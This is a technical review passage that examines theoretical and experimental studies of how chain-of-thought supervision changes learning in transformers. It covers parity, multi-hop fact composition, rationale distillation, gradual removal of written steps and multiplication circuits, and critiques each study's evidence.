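Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that training on written steps makes parity learnable for a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. The number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the input length. At test time, the network relies on its own earlier results, but the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For example, if each of seven steps fails once in a thousand cases, that chance is at most 0.7%. The network reuses a single matrix at every step, so the question of which layer learns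 doesn't apply.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extended the result to a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, where attention depends only on position. The layer averages the values at earlier positions and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. If attention falls equally on two bits, their average is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they agree, so φ returns their product. The layer can therefore combine two bits before any training and only has to learn which two to combine.

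At the start, attention is uniform, so the first step of the 20-bit problem sees z, the average of all 20 bits. Near zero, φ(z) is about −1 + c·z² for some constant c. If y is the correct result of the step, the leading part of the gradient for the attention score of position j is

−2c · E[y · z · x_j] / 20

Since z is an average, y·z·x_j is a sum of products y·x_i·x_j, each divided by 20. The product y·x_i·x_j averages 1 if i and j are the right pair and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore −2c/400 for the two right positions and zero for the other 18, and a large enough gradient step moves nearly all the attention to the right pair. To compute the parity of eight bits directly from the same average, the layer would need products of eight inputs. A similar calculation gives a signal of order 7!/20^8, more than 10,000 times smaller than the signal for a pair.

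Kim and Suzuki prove that, with teacher forcing, one update is enough to learn the parity when the input is long and there are somewhat more than n² examples. Without teacher forcing, log₂ k updates are enough, or three for eight hidden bits, because each level of the tree can be learned only after the one below it. This version needs extra components, including a check that blocks a step until the results it depends on carry information.

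Their lower limit for answer-only training assumes that an adversary adds a small error to each gradient. If the number of examples grows exponentially with n, the model does no better than guessing after any number of updates that grows only as a power of n. The limit is much weaker with less data. Given n^(11+ε) examples, the number of updates has to exceed roughly n^(ε/4). For n = 64 and ε = 1, that is about three updates on a dataset of nearly 5 × 10^21 examples, so the theorem has very little bearing on practical training runs.

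The experiments are more convincing. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer models to find the parity of 32 bits in a 64-bit input, using 100,000 inputs. One model wrote all 31 intermediate and final results but had a loss only on the last. It never did better than guessing, and using several layers instead of one didn't help. The model trained with teacher forcing solved the problem. A model with a loss on every step, but without teacher forcing or the check, reduced its errors on the steps but never got better at the answer. Having room to write steps was therefore not enough, and the model also needed targets for the steps and correct earlier steps to build on.

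Parity is an extreme case, though. When asked for the capital of the country where Cusco is, a model that has only learned to answer with a South American capital already does better than chance. Most reasoning tasks probably reward partial solutions like this, so answer-only training gets more signal from them than from parity.

### Attention narrows to the right positions

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that their one-layer transformer has weights that compute the parity without written steps, so an inability to represent the parity can't explain why it fails without them. Their written steps add one hidden bit at a time to a running parity, so each step depends on the previous result and one new bit.

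With these steps, the number of examples needed grows almost in proportion to n. Without them, it grows exponentially with k if the model is fairly small and training makes only a fixed number of passes over the data. After training with steps, the model puts almost all its attention at each step on the one hidden bit that the step needs.

The proof also gives an order in which the weights learn:

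1. The feed-forward part picks up a weak correlation between the next result and the right bit.
2. This correlation gives the attention part a gradient, which moves attention to that bit.
3. The feed-forward part learns to combine the bit with the running parity.

The attention weights can't change first because Wen and colleagues start the model with the attention output disconnected from the feed-forward part. An ordinary transformer might learn in a different order. Still, measuring gradients only in the attention matrices, as Li and colleagues did, can miss an essential part of the learning.

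Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers. On 30-bit inputs, models trained without steps needed exponentially more examples as the parity grew from 1 bit to 4, regardless of the number of layers. On 100-bit inputs, a one-layer model learned parities of 20 to 100 bits with steps, but without them it reached the limit on training examples before learning a parity of 4 bits.

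Repeating the same examples helped the models without steps. With 20 bits, six of them hidden, and 10,000 examples, almost every model with one to four layers and one to four heads learned the parity within 1,000 passes through the data. A model with steps needed five passes. A four-layer model without steps succeeded with 50,000 examples but failed with a million, possibly because candidate parities are more correlated by chance in a small sample, so the averaged gradient contains more information about the hidden bits. A million examples are close to the full set of 1,048,576 inputs, for which the correlations are zero.

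To measure how narrow attention is, the team used normalised entropy. For a position that can attend to i tokens, it is

normalised entropy = −(Σ over j of a_j · ln a_j) / ln i

where a_j is the share of attention on token j. It is 1 when attention is uniform and 0 when it all falls on one token. Each head's score for a text is the lowest value at any position. In the successful four-layer run without steps, the entropy fell gradually while the loss stayed flat, and accuracy jumped once all the heads had become narrow. In the failed run it stayed high.

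The team then measured the language model Qwen2-7B on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and found lower entropy when the text included a worked solution. This is weak evidence because the score is a minimum over positions. The model reads from left to right, so it processes the question identically with or without the solution. Adding the solution adds many positions where a lower value could occur, so the score would tend to fall even if the solution had no special structure. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was trained further on mathematical text, had lower entropy than Qwen2-7B on the same solutions. This comparison holds length constant, but the further training changed much more than the presence of written steps.

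### Positions are not layers

In a sense, sparse attention supports the idea that CoT supervision concentrates learning, but the concentration is within a single layer. In Kim and Suzuki's one-layer model with 20 bits, eight of them hidden, the seven steps have 161 attention scores in total, and only 14 have to rise. Because the model has one layer, its effective number of layers is 1 before and after training, whatever the target text, so these proofs can't show that learning moved from some layers to others.

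In a deeper model, attention could become narrow in every layer at once. In Wen and colleagues' four-layer run, every head in all four layers had concentrated on a few positions before the accuracy jumped.

Written steps can also change which weights learn within a layer. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, trained a one-layer model to recover the weight vector w of a linear rule y = w·x from examples. Each written step is an improved estimate:

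new w = old w − η · average of x_i · (x_i · old w − y_i)

Only three blocks of the model's weights affect its prediction, and the others stay at zero if they start there. One of the three multiplies the old estimate. Without written steps, that estimate is always its starting value of zero, so the block has no effect and gets no gradient. With written steps, the block becomes useful from the second step on. The target text therefore determines whether some weights learn, though these weights are again in a single layer.

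An intermediate target can direct the training signal to one part of a deeper network if its loss is applied to that part. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to take k images of lines and output whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. A first sub-network scored each image, and a second combined the scores. With a loss only on the final answer, training worked for one or two images but failed for three. With an added loss on the first sub-network's scores, it also worked for larger sets. When the loss was only on the answer, the signal-to-noise ratio in the first sub-network's last layer, measured before training, was extremely small for three or more images.

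The loss on a written trace is applied at the transformer's final output rather than at a middle layer. The trace determines what the model should produce at each step, but not which layers should produce it.

### Moving the steps into the layers

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, do have a result about several layers. They train a transformer with log₂ k layers on parity and replace the written steps with blanks, one level of the tree at a time. For eight hidden bits, the schedule is:

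| Stage | Results replaced with blanks | Layer that learns | What it learns to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | Four parities of two bits |
| 2 | The four parities of two bits | 2 | Two parities of four bits |
| 3 | Those and the two parities of four bits | 3 | The answer |

By the end of training, the model gives the answer in a single pass with no written steps. The proof requires one update per stage and somewhat more than n² examples for each. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of them hidden, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 training steps. Each layer corresponded to one level of steps, and its attention settled on the two earlier results that each of those steps had to combine.

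The researchers designed the model to sort reasoning into layers, so this result doesn't prove that CoT supervision causes the sorting. Fixed gates let each layer write new results only at the positions for its own level of the tree. At other positions, they pass on what is already there. At each stage, the loss is computed from the output of the layer being trained. In the proof, rounding the weights after every update keeps the earlier layers unchanged. The experiment used the same simplified architecture, so its attention maps confirm that training can produce this arrangement within the built-in constraints, but they don't show that a model would develop it without them.

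Kim and Suzuki's single layer solves the same tree by running several times and writing down its results. Huang and colleagues' model has no written results to rely on at the end, so it needs a separate layer for each level of the tree. On this problem, the layers divide the work when the steps disappear from the text, while a model that keeps writing the steps can reuse one layer.

An ordinary transformer has no gates tied to the levels of a tree. It could combine the first pairs in layer 1 or layer 5, split one step between several layers, or do the same work in more than one place. Researchers have to train ordinary transformers and look inside them to find out which of these happens.

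## Small transformers that learn to combine facts

Two teams have trained ordinary transformers from scratch on invented facts, with and without written steps, and then examined their layers. In both studies, only the models trained with steps learned to chain facts that had never appeared in a chain before. The steps changed how the models computed mainly by letting the same layers run several times. Neither team compared how much each layer's weights changed under the two kinds of training, so the results are better evidence about where computation happens than about where learning is concentrated.

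### Facts that training never combines

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 invented entities and 200 invented relations, each with its own token. Every entity has 20 random facts, for 40,000 in total. In the earlier example, a single fact would be "Cusco, country → Peru" and a two-hop question would be "Cusco, country, capital → Lima". Peru is the bridge entity because it connects the two facts. The CoT target for the two-hop question is just "Peru, Lima".

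The team put 95% of the facts in an in-distribution (ID) group and 5% in an out-of-distribution (OOD) group. The training data contains all the individual facts from both groups, but its two-hop questions use only ID facts. The ID test uses new two-hop questions about ID facts. The OOD test uses two-hop questions about OOD facts, which the model has learned individually but never had to combine.

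The main experiment uses 7.2 two-hop training questions for every ID fact, or about 274,000 in all. The ID facts could form roughly 720,000 such questions, so plenty remain for the ID test.

Yao and colleagues state that the relations in the ID questions don't appear in the OOD questions. This can hardly be true if they split the facts at random, as their description of the data suggests, because there are only 40,000 ordered pairs of relations and 274,000 training questions would cover nearly all of them. The OOD test would then require the model to use a known fact in a situation where it has never needed that fact before, rather than to make a new kind of combination.

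### Grokking without steps, fast learning with them

Both copies of the model had eight layers in the style of GPT-2. The answer-only copy showed grokking, where a model first memorises its training examples and starts to get new ones right only after much more training. Its ID accuracy eventually became high, but its OOD accuracy showed no sign of improving, even after millions of updates.

The copy trained with chain of thought reached nearly perfect in-distribution accuracy after about 4,000 updates, and its out-of-distribution accuracy rose too. A two-layer model with the same kind of training got 99.4% of the out-of-distribution questions right after 20,000 updates. Models with two, four and eight layers behaved similarly, but the larger ones needed fewer updates.

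As with parity, the steps turn one hard prediction into several easier ones. But here, answer-only training eventually worked on ID questions, so a weak training signal can't be the only reason it failed on OOD questions.

After CoT training on two-hop questions, the model still couldn't answer three-hop questions directly, although it did well when the team split each one into two overlapping two-hop questions. In the revised version of the study, *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a model whose training included three-hop questions got over 90% of them right on both tests.

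The revised version also includes a theorem about OOD error:

error² ≤ (2R²α / N) · [D(step) + D(answer given step)]

N is the number of training examples, α is the share of test questions that are OOD, and R limits how widely the loss varies. Each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the training and test distributions match and grows as they move apart. Training with steps should make both terms small, because the model has been trained on each step.

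The theorem doesn't prove that steps help. The sum in brackets is always at least as large as the divergence for the answer alone, so for the same distributions this bound is no tighter than the corresponding bound without steps. The advantage comes from assuming that CoT training brings both terms close to zero, which only the experiments can support. The theorem also doesn't involve layers.

### Two passes through the same layers

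Yao and colleagues combined the logit lens with causal tracing to find out how the CoT model worked. They ran the model again with one token swapped for a random one of the same type, such as one relation for another, then copied states from this altered run into the original run. If copying a state left the top prediction unchanged, they removed that state from their diagram of the circuit.

The remaining circuit has two stages. In the first, the input is "Cusco, country, capital". At the position of "capital", the logit lens gives "Peru" from layer 3 for ID questions and from layer 5 for OOD questions. The residual stream carries this to the output, and the model outputs "Peru". In the second stage, the input is "Cusco, country, capital, Peru", and the model uses only "capital" and "Peru" to produce "Lima".

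Both stages run through the same eight layers with the same weights, so they are separated in time, not by layer. They also don't need much depth, since the team found the same two-stage circuit in a two-layer model. In another check, the team ran a CoT-trained model's layers twice on a question that ended in a blank, without writing the bridge entity. The right answer was still readable in the last layer, although they report no accuracy for this check.

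### Why a fact may have to be learned twice

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found a circuit in answer-only models that does both lookups in one pass, and Yao and colleagues reproduced it. For ID questions, "Peru" becomes readable at layer 5, at the position of "country", and layers 5 to 8 use it to find "Lima". No such circuit forms for OOD questions.

The model learns much of the first half of this circuit from the single facts. A transformer that reads from left to right has the same state at "country" whether or not "capital" comes next, so training on "Cusco, country → Peru" already teaches it to produce "Peru" at that position. The two-hop questions have to teach it to use that result.

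The second lookup probably explains the OOD failure. The bridge entity isn't available until layer 5, so the layers above have to contain the fact "Peru, capital → Lima". Two-hop questions train the model to store ID facts there as well as in the lower layers, which answer single-fact questions. An OOD fact only appears on its own in training, so one copy in the lower layers is enough to keep the loss down, and the model isn't trained to store another higher up. With written steps, the second lookup starts again from the first layer, so one copy can be enough.

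Yao and colleagues give the related explanation that the model represents the same entity differently at different depths. If the idea of two copies is right, an answer-only model should be able to answer questions whose first fact is OOD and whose second is ID. The team's OOD test can't show whether it can, because it combines OOD facts only with each other.

Separate evidence suggests that unwritten steps use up layers. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) probed a model that had learned to solve problems without writing out its work. The intermediate results appeared one after another, and in problems with more steps, each result appeared in a later layer.

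If this explanation is right, CoT supervision reduces the number of layers that have to learn each fact. That would be a form of concentration, but it would come from reusing the lower layers rather than from specialised reasoning layers. This is only an inference from how the finished models work. Yao and colleagues plotted gradient norms by layer only for the CoT run, so there is no plot for training without CoT to compare them with.

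### Does the bridge entity appear earlier with steps?

The first version of the study didn't compare the depth of the bridge entity with and without CoT training. The revised version does:

| Training | Test questions | Where "Peru" is readable | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | ID | at "capital" | 3 |
| CoT | OOD | at "capital" | 5 |
| Answer-only | ID | at "country" | 5 |
| Answer-only | OOD | no circuit | – |

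Yao and colleagues conclude that CoT training makes the intermediate result available in shallower layers, which leaves more layers for the second hop. This is the closest either study comes to claiming that training on written steps gives layers different functions, but the evidence for Yao and colleagues' conclusion is weak.

The two ID figures come from different positions in the text. The answer-only model needs the bridge at "country", where later positions can use it, while the CoT model needs it at "capital", where it has to write its first step. A fair comparison would track the bridge at both positions in both models. It would also need several training runs, since two models could easily differ by two layers by chance.

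The idea that an earlier bridge leaves more layers for the second hop doesn't fit the CoT circuit either. In that circuit, the second hop happens in a new pass with all eight layers available, however late the bridge appeared in the first pass. The OOD questions confirm this, since the CoT model can still answer them even though their bridge appears at layer 5, as late as in the answer-only model.

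### Errors in the first and second steps

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the training traces are wrong. They replaced the bridge entity, the final answer or both with random entities and trained a two-layer model for 20,000 updates. These are the percentages of questions it got right:

| Traces with an error | Test | Only first step wrong | Both steps wrong | Only second step wrong |
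|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ID | 53.3 | 55.4 | 99.0 |
| 5% | OOD | 51.3 | 53.7 | 97.8 |
| 20% | ID | 10.6 | 11.5 | 95.1 |
| 20% | OOD | 7.5 | 8.4 | 77.6 |
| 40% | ID | 1.8 | 2.1 | 86.6 |
| 40% | OOD | 0.3 | 0.3 | 49.1 |

A wrong first step does as much damage as two wrong steps, probably because it spoils both predictions. If the trace for Cusco is "Chile, Lima", the model learns that Cusco is in Chile and that Lima is Chile's capital. If the trace is "Peru, Quito", the first lookup is still right. This explanation assumes that the model receives the written bridge as input. The revised version defines the loss using the model's own prediction of the bridge instead, which would make the damage to the second step less direct.

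The effect is surprisingly large. An average ID fact is the first hop in about seven training questions, so when 20% of the traces are wrong, most of the evidence about that fact is still right, and a model that followed the majority would do well. The model's ID accuracy was 10.6%, which is closer to what would happen if one wrong trace were enough to keep it from learning a fact. The chance that all seven traces are correct is 0.8^7, or 21%.

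The team found that one of the model's errors came from a bad trace of this kind, which began with the same entity and first relation as the test question. When they gave the model only that entity and relation, it still ranked the right bridge first. The first written step therefore depends on more than the lookup that answers the single-fact question.

Learning to fit the bad traces must damage the general procedure for combining facts, as well as the model's knowledge of the facts in those traces. OOD facts never appear in a training trace, yet OOD accuracy falls just as far.

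Language models that can already calculate are much less sensitive to missing or false results in their training solutions. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions to mathematics problems after deleting or falsifying some of the calculated results. At the highest noise setting, the model solved 68.8% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 69.4% after training on clean solutions and 19.2% after training on answers alone. The worked solutions probably taught the model to write out its calculations more than they taught it arithmetic. The small transformers had no such knowledge before training, so the content of each step mattered much more for them.

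### Looking up facts side by side or in a chain

Pengmei and colleagues used tasks that need different combinations of lookups. They invented 1,000 entities and put 90% of them in the ID group and 10% in the OOD group. Their 12-layer models saw all the single facts in training, but saw questions that combine facts only for ID entities. The OOD test used only the other entities. The four tasks were:

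- **Comparison:** find which of k entities has the highest or lowest value of an attribute, such as height. The trace lists the values.
- **Sorting:** put k entities in order. The trace lists each entity with its value.
- **Composition:** follow a chain of k facts. The trace lists the bridge entities.
- **Intersection:** find the one entity that meets k conditions. The trace lists all the entities that meet each condition.

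All the models got every ID question right. Their OOD accuracies, with 12.6 combined training questions per single fact, were:

| Task | k | Answer, with CoT | Answer, answer-only | Trace, with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sorting | 3 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Sorting | 4 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Composition | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Composition | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
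| Intersection | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Intersection | 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The composition results agree with those of Yao and colleagues. The comparison results fit the idea that answer-only models store some facts twice. To compare three heights, a model can look up all three at the same time in its lower layers. The upper layers then only have to find the largest number, which works the same way for every entity. No fact has to be stored in the upper layers, and the answer-only model does well on entities it has never had to compare.

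Sorting is harder to explain this way. It also needs only side-by-side lookups, but the answer-only model fails at it. Values range from 0 to 100 in the sorting task and from 0 to 20 in the comparison task, and sorting requires the model to get the whole order right instead of just one end of it. The final step may be too hard to do in one pass, whatever the layers store.

On the intersection task, correct steps aren't always enough. Pengmei and colleagues tried several trace formats. In the simplest, the model listed the entities for each condition and then gave the answer, which was the one entity in both lists. For OOD entities, its lists were perfect, but its answers were right only 1% of the time. Adding a counting step didn't solve the problem. Written steps help only if the model can carry out every step, including the last, for new entities.

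The benefit also depends on the architecture. The team trained a same-sized Mamba model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Its out-of-distribution accuracy on the comparison task stayed near zero with and without traces.

### How much faster training is with steps

Pengmei and colleagues describe CoT supervision as a catalyst that speeds up grokking. To measure this, they fitted a curve to OOD accuracy during training:

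accuracy after t updates = L / (1 + exp(−s · (log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀)))

L is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t₀ is the number of updates needed to reach half of L, and s is the steepness. When the task was to find the highest of three values and the model had the smallest amount of combined data, t₀ was 16,000 with traces and 120,000 without. L was 0.94 with traces and 0.60 without.

With three and a half times as much combined data, t₀ was 12,000 with traces and 65,000 without, and the ceiling was slightly higher without traces, at 0.99 compared with 0.95. The fitted ceilings are extrapolations (one is 1.05, which is impossible), so they don't show that answer-only training wins in the end. On the comparison task, the steps seem to save data and time more than they make something new possible, whereas on composition, training fails completely without them and succeeds completely with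 them.

### Right answers with wrong traces

Partway through CoT training, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace. Pengmei and colleagues measured this as a gap:

gap = accuracy of the answer − accuracy of the trace and answer together

In comparison and sorting, the gap was close to zero at first because the model got almost nothing right. It then grew before shrinking late in training. Harder versions of the tasks had larger gaps that took longer to close. The team concluded that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow their own steps.

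If so, the answer would depend on a route through the layers that doesn't use the written steps, at least for part of training. But the gap is weak evidence of this. Suppose the true values are 12, 7 and 19, and the model writes 12, 8 and 19. The written steps count as wrong, but a model that follows them faithfully will still pick the right entity.

In sorting, the scoring alone can make the answer score higher than the score for the trace and answer together, because an answer gets partial credit for each entity in the right place, while the two together get credit only if everything is right. Pengmei and colleagues also report that the traces became accurate faster than the answers did, which is hard to reconcile with a model that learns the answers first.

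A better test is to change what the model has written and see whether its answer changes. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measured how much the internal states of trace tokens affect the answers of existing language models. Some models wrote plausible traces but hardly relied on them. Bypassing the written steps is therefore not limited to a passing phase in the training of small transformers.

### What the probes can see

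Pengmei and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer to the comparison task from each layer. In the answer-only model, probe accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle and was highest near the output. In the CoT model, it was high at every depth. This difference could come from a change in the input rather than a major change in how the layers divide the work.

By the time the CoT model gives its answer, the text already contains the three values, so the model only has to find the largest and match it to an entity. The answer-only model has to look up the values first. Even if the two models had learned nearly the same lookups in the same layers, a probe placed after the trace would find the answer in an earlier layer of the CoT model.

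It isn't clear where the team placed the probe. They explain the result by saying that the trace is already in the context, but in their appendix, they put the probe at the last token of the question, before the trace begins. If the appendix is right, the lowest layers of the CoT model must contain the answer before the model has written a single value. That would be remarkable, and the team's explanation couldn't account for it. It seems more likely that the probe was placed after the trace.

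The appendix also describes a probe that would give a fairer comparison. It reads an entity's value at that entity's position in the question. Both models have received the same tokens by that point, so a difference in depth would have to come from what they had learned.

### Why one study finds stages and the other doesn't

For causal tracing, Pengmei and colleagues changed a token in the question and measured how much each state copied from that run affected the right answer:

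effect = log p(answer, normal run) − log p(answer, after copying)

For example, if copying a state lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1. On comparison and sorting, the important states of the answer-only models were in layers 1 to 7, while the CoT models had no clear site for such states. On composition, the CoT model had a clear series of important states in the middle and upper layers.

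The content of the traces may explain much of this pattern. A sorting trace repeats every entity with its value, so the model can work out the order from the trace alone, and disturbing the question at that stage should have little effect. A composition trace gives only the bridge entity, so the model still needs the second relation from the question, and disturbing that relation changes the answer. Comparison fits this explanation less well, because its trace gives the values without the names. The model may copy the names into the states of the trace tokens as it writes, so that no single position is essential.

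Pengmei and colleagues conclude that CoT supervision moves computation from late layers towards earlier and more distributed representations. Their causal tracing doesn't support the "earlier" part. The important states were in the first seven of 12 layers in the answer-only models, but in later layers in the CoT composition model.

The staged circuit and the distributed computation are less contradictory than they seem. On composition, the only task both teams studied, both found computation in a definite order. Their methods would also produce different pictures of the same model. Yao and colleagues traced the bridge entity and the final answer separately, which reveals two stages. Pengmei's team traced only the final answer, after the model had already written its steps, so their trace leaves out the computation that produced those steps. Yao's team also discarded any state that didn't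 change the top prediction, so their diagram would omit states that make only small contributions, which a graded measure of probability would include.

*Bypassing the Rationale* found that in existing language models, too, trace tokens often affect the answer through a narrow band of layers, but in models trained specifically for reasoning, the influence could extend beyond that band. If this training is the cause, it makes more layers depend on the written steps. However, a layer can start to respond to a trace because the layers below it have changed, even if its own weights have barely changed.

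## Training with steps that are scrambled, moved after the answer or gradually removed

Small models trained to answer short commonsense questions benefit more from written steps placed after the answer than from steps placed before it, even when the words in the later steps are in random order. Steps that come too late to use or make no sense shouldn't help if CoT supervision works by teaching a model to reason through its written steps. On long multiplication, a model can keep the ability it gained from written steps after training has removed all of them, as long as they are removed slowly. Training on written steps can therefore improve a model's weights even if the model doesn't use written steps to work out its answer at test time.

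### Rationales before and after the answer

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small student model learns from text a larger teacher model writes. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, saw each question with its correct answer and wrote a short justification, or rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The three multiple-choice tasks were CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (everyday physics, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster).

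These are the percentages of right answers, averaged over the three students:

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
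| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 50 |

Compared with answer-only training, putting a rationale before the answer added 5.0 points on average, and putting it after the answer added 8.3. Putting it after was better for every student model on every task, though only by half a point for GPT-2 on OpenBookQA.

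### How later text can improve an earlier answer

In the Cusco example, the training text with the rationale last would be the question followed by "Lima. Cusco is in Peru." The loss is

loss = −log p(answer | question) − log p(rationale | question, answer)

At test time, the student predicts "Lima" right after the question mark, from the same input as an answer-only student. The two students differ only in their weights, so training on the rationale must have changed the weights that produce the answer.

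Training on a rationale placed after the answer can still improve the answer in two ways. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country that contains Cusco, and the rationale after the answer "Lima" mentions "Peru". Each layer uses the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to produce "Peru" in the rationale also process the question. The rationale's loss can also train the model to compute things in advance while it reads the question, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. If retrieving "Peru" at the word "Cusco" helps the model predict the rationale, the model can also use "Peru" to predict "Lima". Both effects can reach every layer, and nothing in the loss restricts them to the layers that reason.

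The rationales may also have taught the students facts more than reasoning. Mistral-7B-Instruct is much larger than GPT-2 and probably knows more about the world. A rationale such as "Bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds" gives the student information that the answer "B" doesn't.

### Shuffled words and key words

Shuffling the rationale's tokens lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points on average when the rationale comes after the answer, but accuracy collapses when the rationale comes first. On QuaRel, it falls well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the students must often have failed to give a valid answer rather than simply choosing the wrong option.

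A related test by Wadhwa and colleagues suggests a reason for the collapse. They replaced some of the rationale's tokens with a mask symbol. When most of the tokens before the answer were masks, the student models learned to write long runs of masks and often reached the length limit without answering. The collapse therefore exaggerates how much coherent reasoning contributes. When the rationale came after the answer, the benefit lasted until masks covered more than 60% of the tokens.

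The key tokens were identified using integrated gradients. This method estimates each token's influence on the output by averaging gradients as the input changes from a neutral one to the real one. The rationales averaged 36 tokens, and the 15 most influential worked about as well as the whole text. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster".

They also included the answer, "B", so part of the benefit could come from training on the answer twice. More words to predict aren't enough, since 15 words close in meaning to the answer gave no consistent benefit. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer.

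The team's printed rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because". If many rationales begin this way, students trained to write the rationale first would also choose an answer before giving any reasons, and the comparison would be a poor test of reasoning before answering.

### An answer that becomes readable in earlier layers

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured where the answer emerged in the GPT-2 students, using a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer. On questions that all the students had answered correctly, the right answer had a probability above 0.6 in 80% of cases by about layer 44 after answer-only training, layer 39 after training with the rationale before the answer, and layer 32 after training with the rationale after it. Judging by these layer numbers, the students were the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers.

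The result fits the idea that rationales improve how lower layers represent the question, but the layer where a student passes a fixed threshold also depends on how confident its final answer is. If one student ends with a probability of 0.95 and another with 0.65, the first will probably pass 0.6 in an earlier layer, even if both build up the answer in the same layers. The lens also can't show which weights changed, since changes in lower layers alone could produce the same result.

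### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, started with ordinary CoT supervision and then deleted the trace from its beginning, a few tokens at a time. After t updates, the number of deleted tokens is

s(t) = Δ · t / T, rounded down

T is the number of updates in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per pass, which was 8. For 12 × 34, the full text shows 48 + 360 before the answer, 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. Training first deletes the 8 of 48, then the 4, and so on until only the question and answer remain. A nine-digit multiplication has a trace of 246 tokens, so deleting it takes about 31 passes.

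These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model | Task | With written steps | Answer-only training | After gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 × 4 digits | 100 | 29 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 × 5 digits | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7 × 7 digits | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 × 9 digits | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | GSM8K | 44 | 17 | 35 |
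| Phi-3 3.8B | GSM8K | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 68 | 38 | 51 |

By the end of gradual removal, the architecture and target text are the same as in answer-only training. GPT-2 Small can therefore multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps, but it learns to do so only when training starts with written steps, not from answer-only training. On GSM8K, gradual removal recovers much less of the benefit of written steps, and almost none for Phi-3.

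The procedure is fragile. Deleting a token changes the loss abruptly, while Adam's running averages still reflect the old loss, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser after each deletion. They also deleted a few extra tokens about 2% of the time to prepare the model for the next stage. Training on seven-digit multiplication failed when either measure was removed, and when 16 tokens were deleted per pass instead of 8. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, and one of them failed.

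Deleting from the end of the trace also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the work of early steps over all the positions in the question, while late steps depend on earlier results and have only a few positions left before the answer. The older *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a model to imitate a teacher's internal states, but put all the reasoning at the last position of the question. That model reached 97% on four-digit multiplication and only 10% on five-digit. A model may therefore need several positions as well as several layers to do the work of the deleted steps.

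### Which layers take over the deleted steps

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) repeated the gradual removal of steps with a two-layer transformer trained from scratch on four-digit multiplication. It got every test problem right. With answer-only training, the same two-layer model and a 12-layer model each got about 1% right.

Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and let a_i and b_j be the digits of the two factors. For each digit of the product, the model needs a running sum:

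running sum_k = (sum of a_i · b_j over all i + j = k) + carry_(k−1)

The last digit of the running sum is digit k of the product, and any remaining digits form the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2·4 = 8, 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and 1·3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry from 10. Their last digits, starting from the ones place, are 8, 0 and 4, so the product is 408.

In the successful model, each attention head in layer 1 attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores the result at the current position. When the model later predicts a digit of the product, layer 2 attends to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. A linear probe in layer 2 could recover the running sum far more accurately in this model than in the answer-only model.

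The output of such a head is a weighted sum of two digit vectors. This sum identifies the pair of digits but is not their product, although Bai and colleagues call the stored results products. A non-linear part of the model, such as an MLP, has to do the multiplication.

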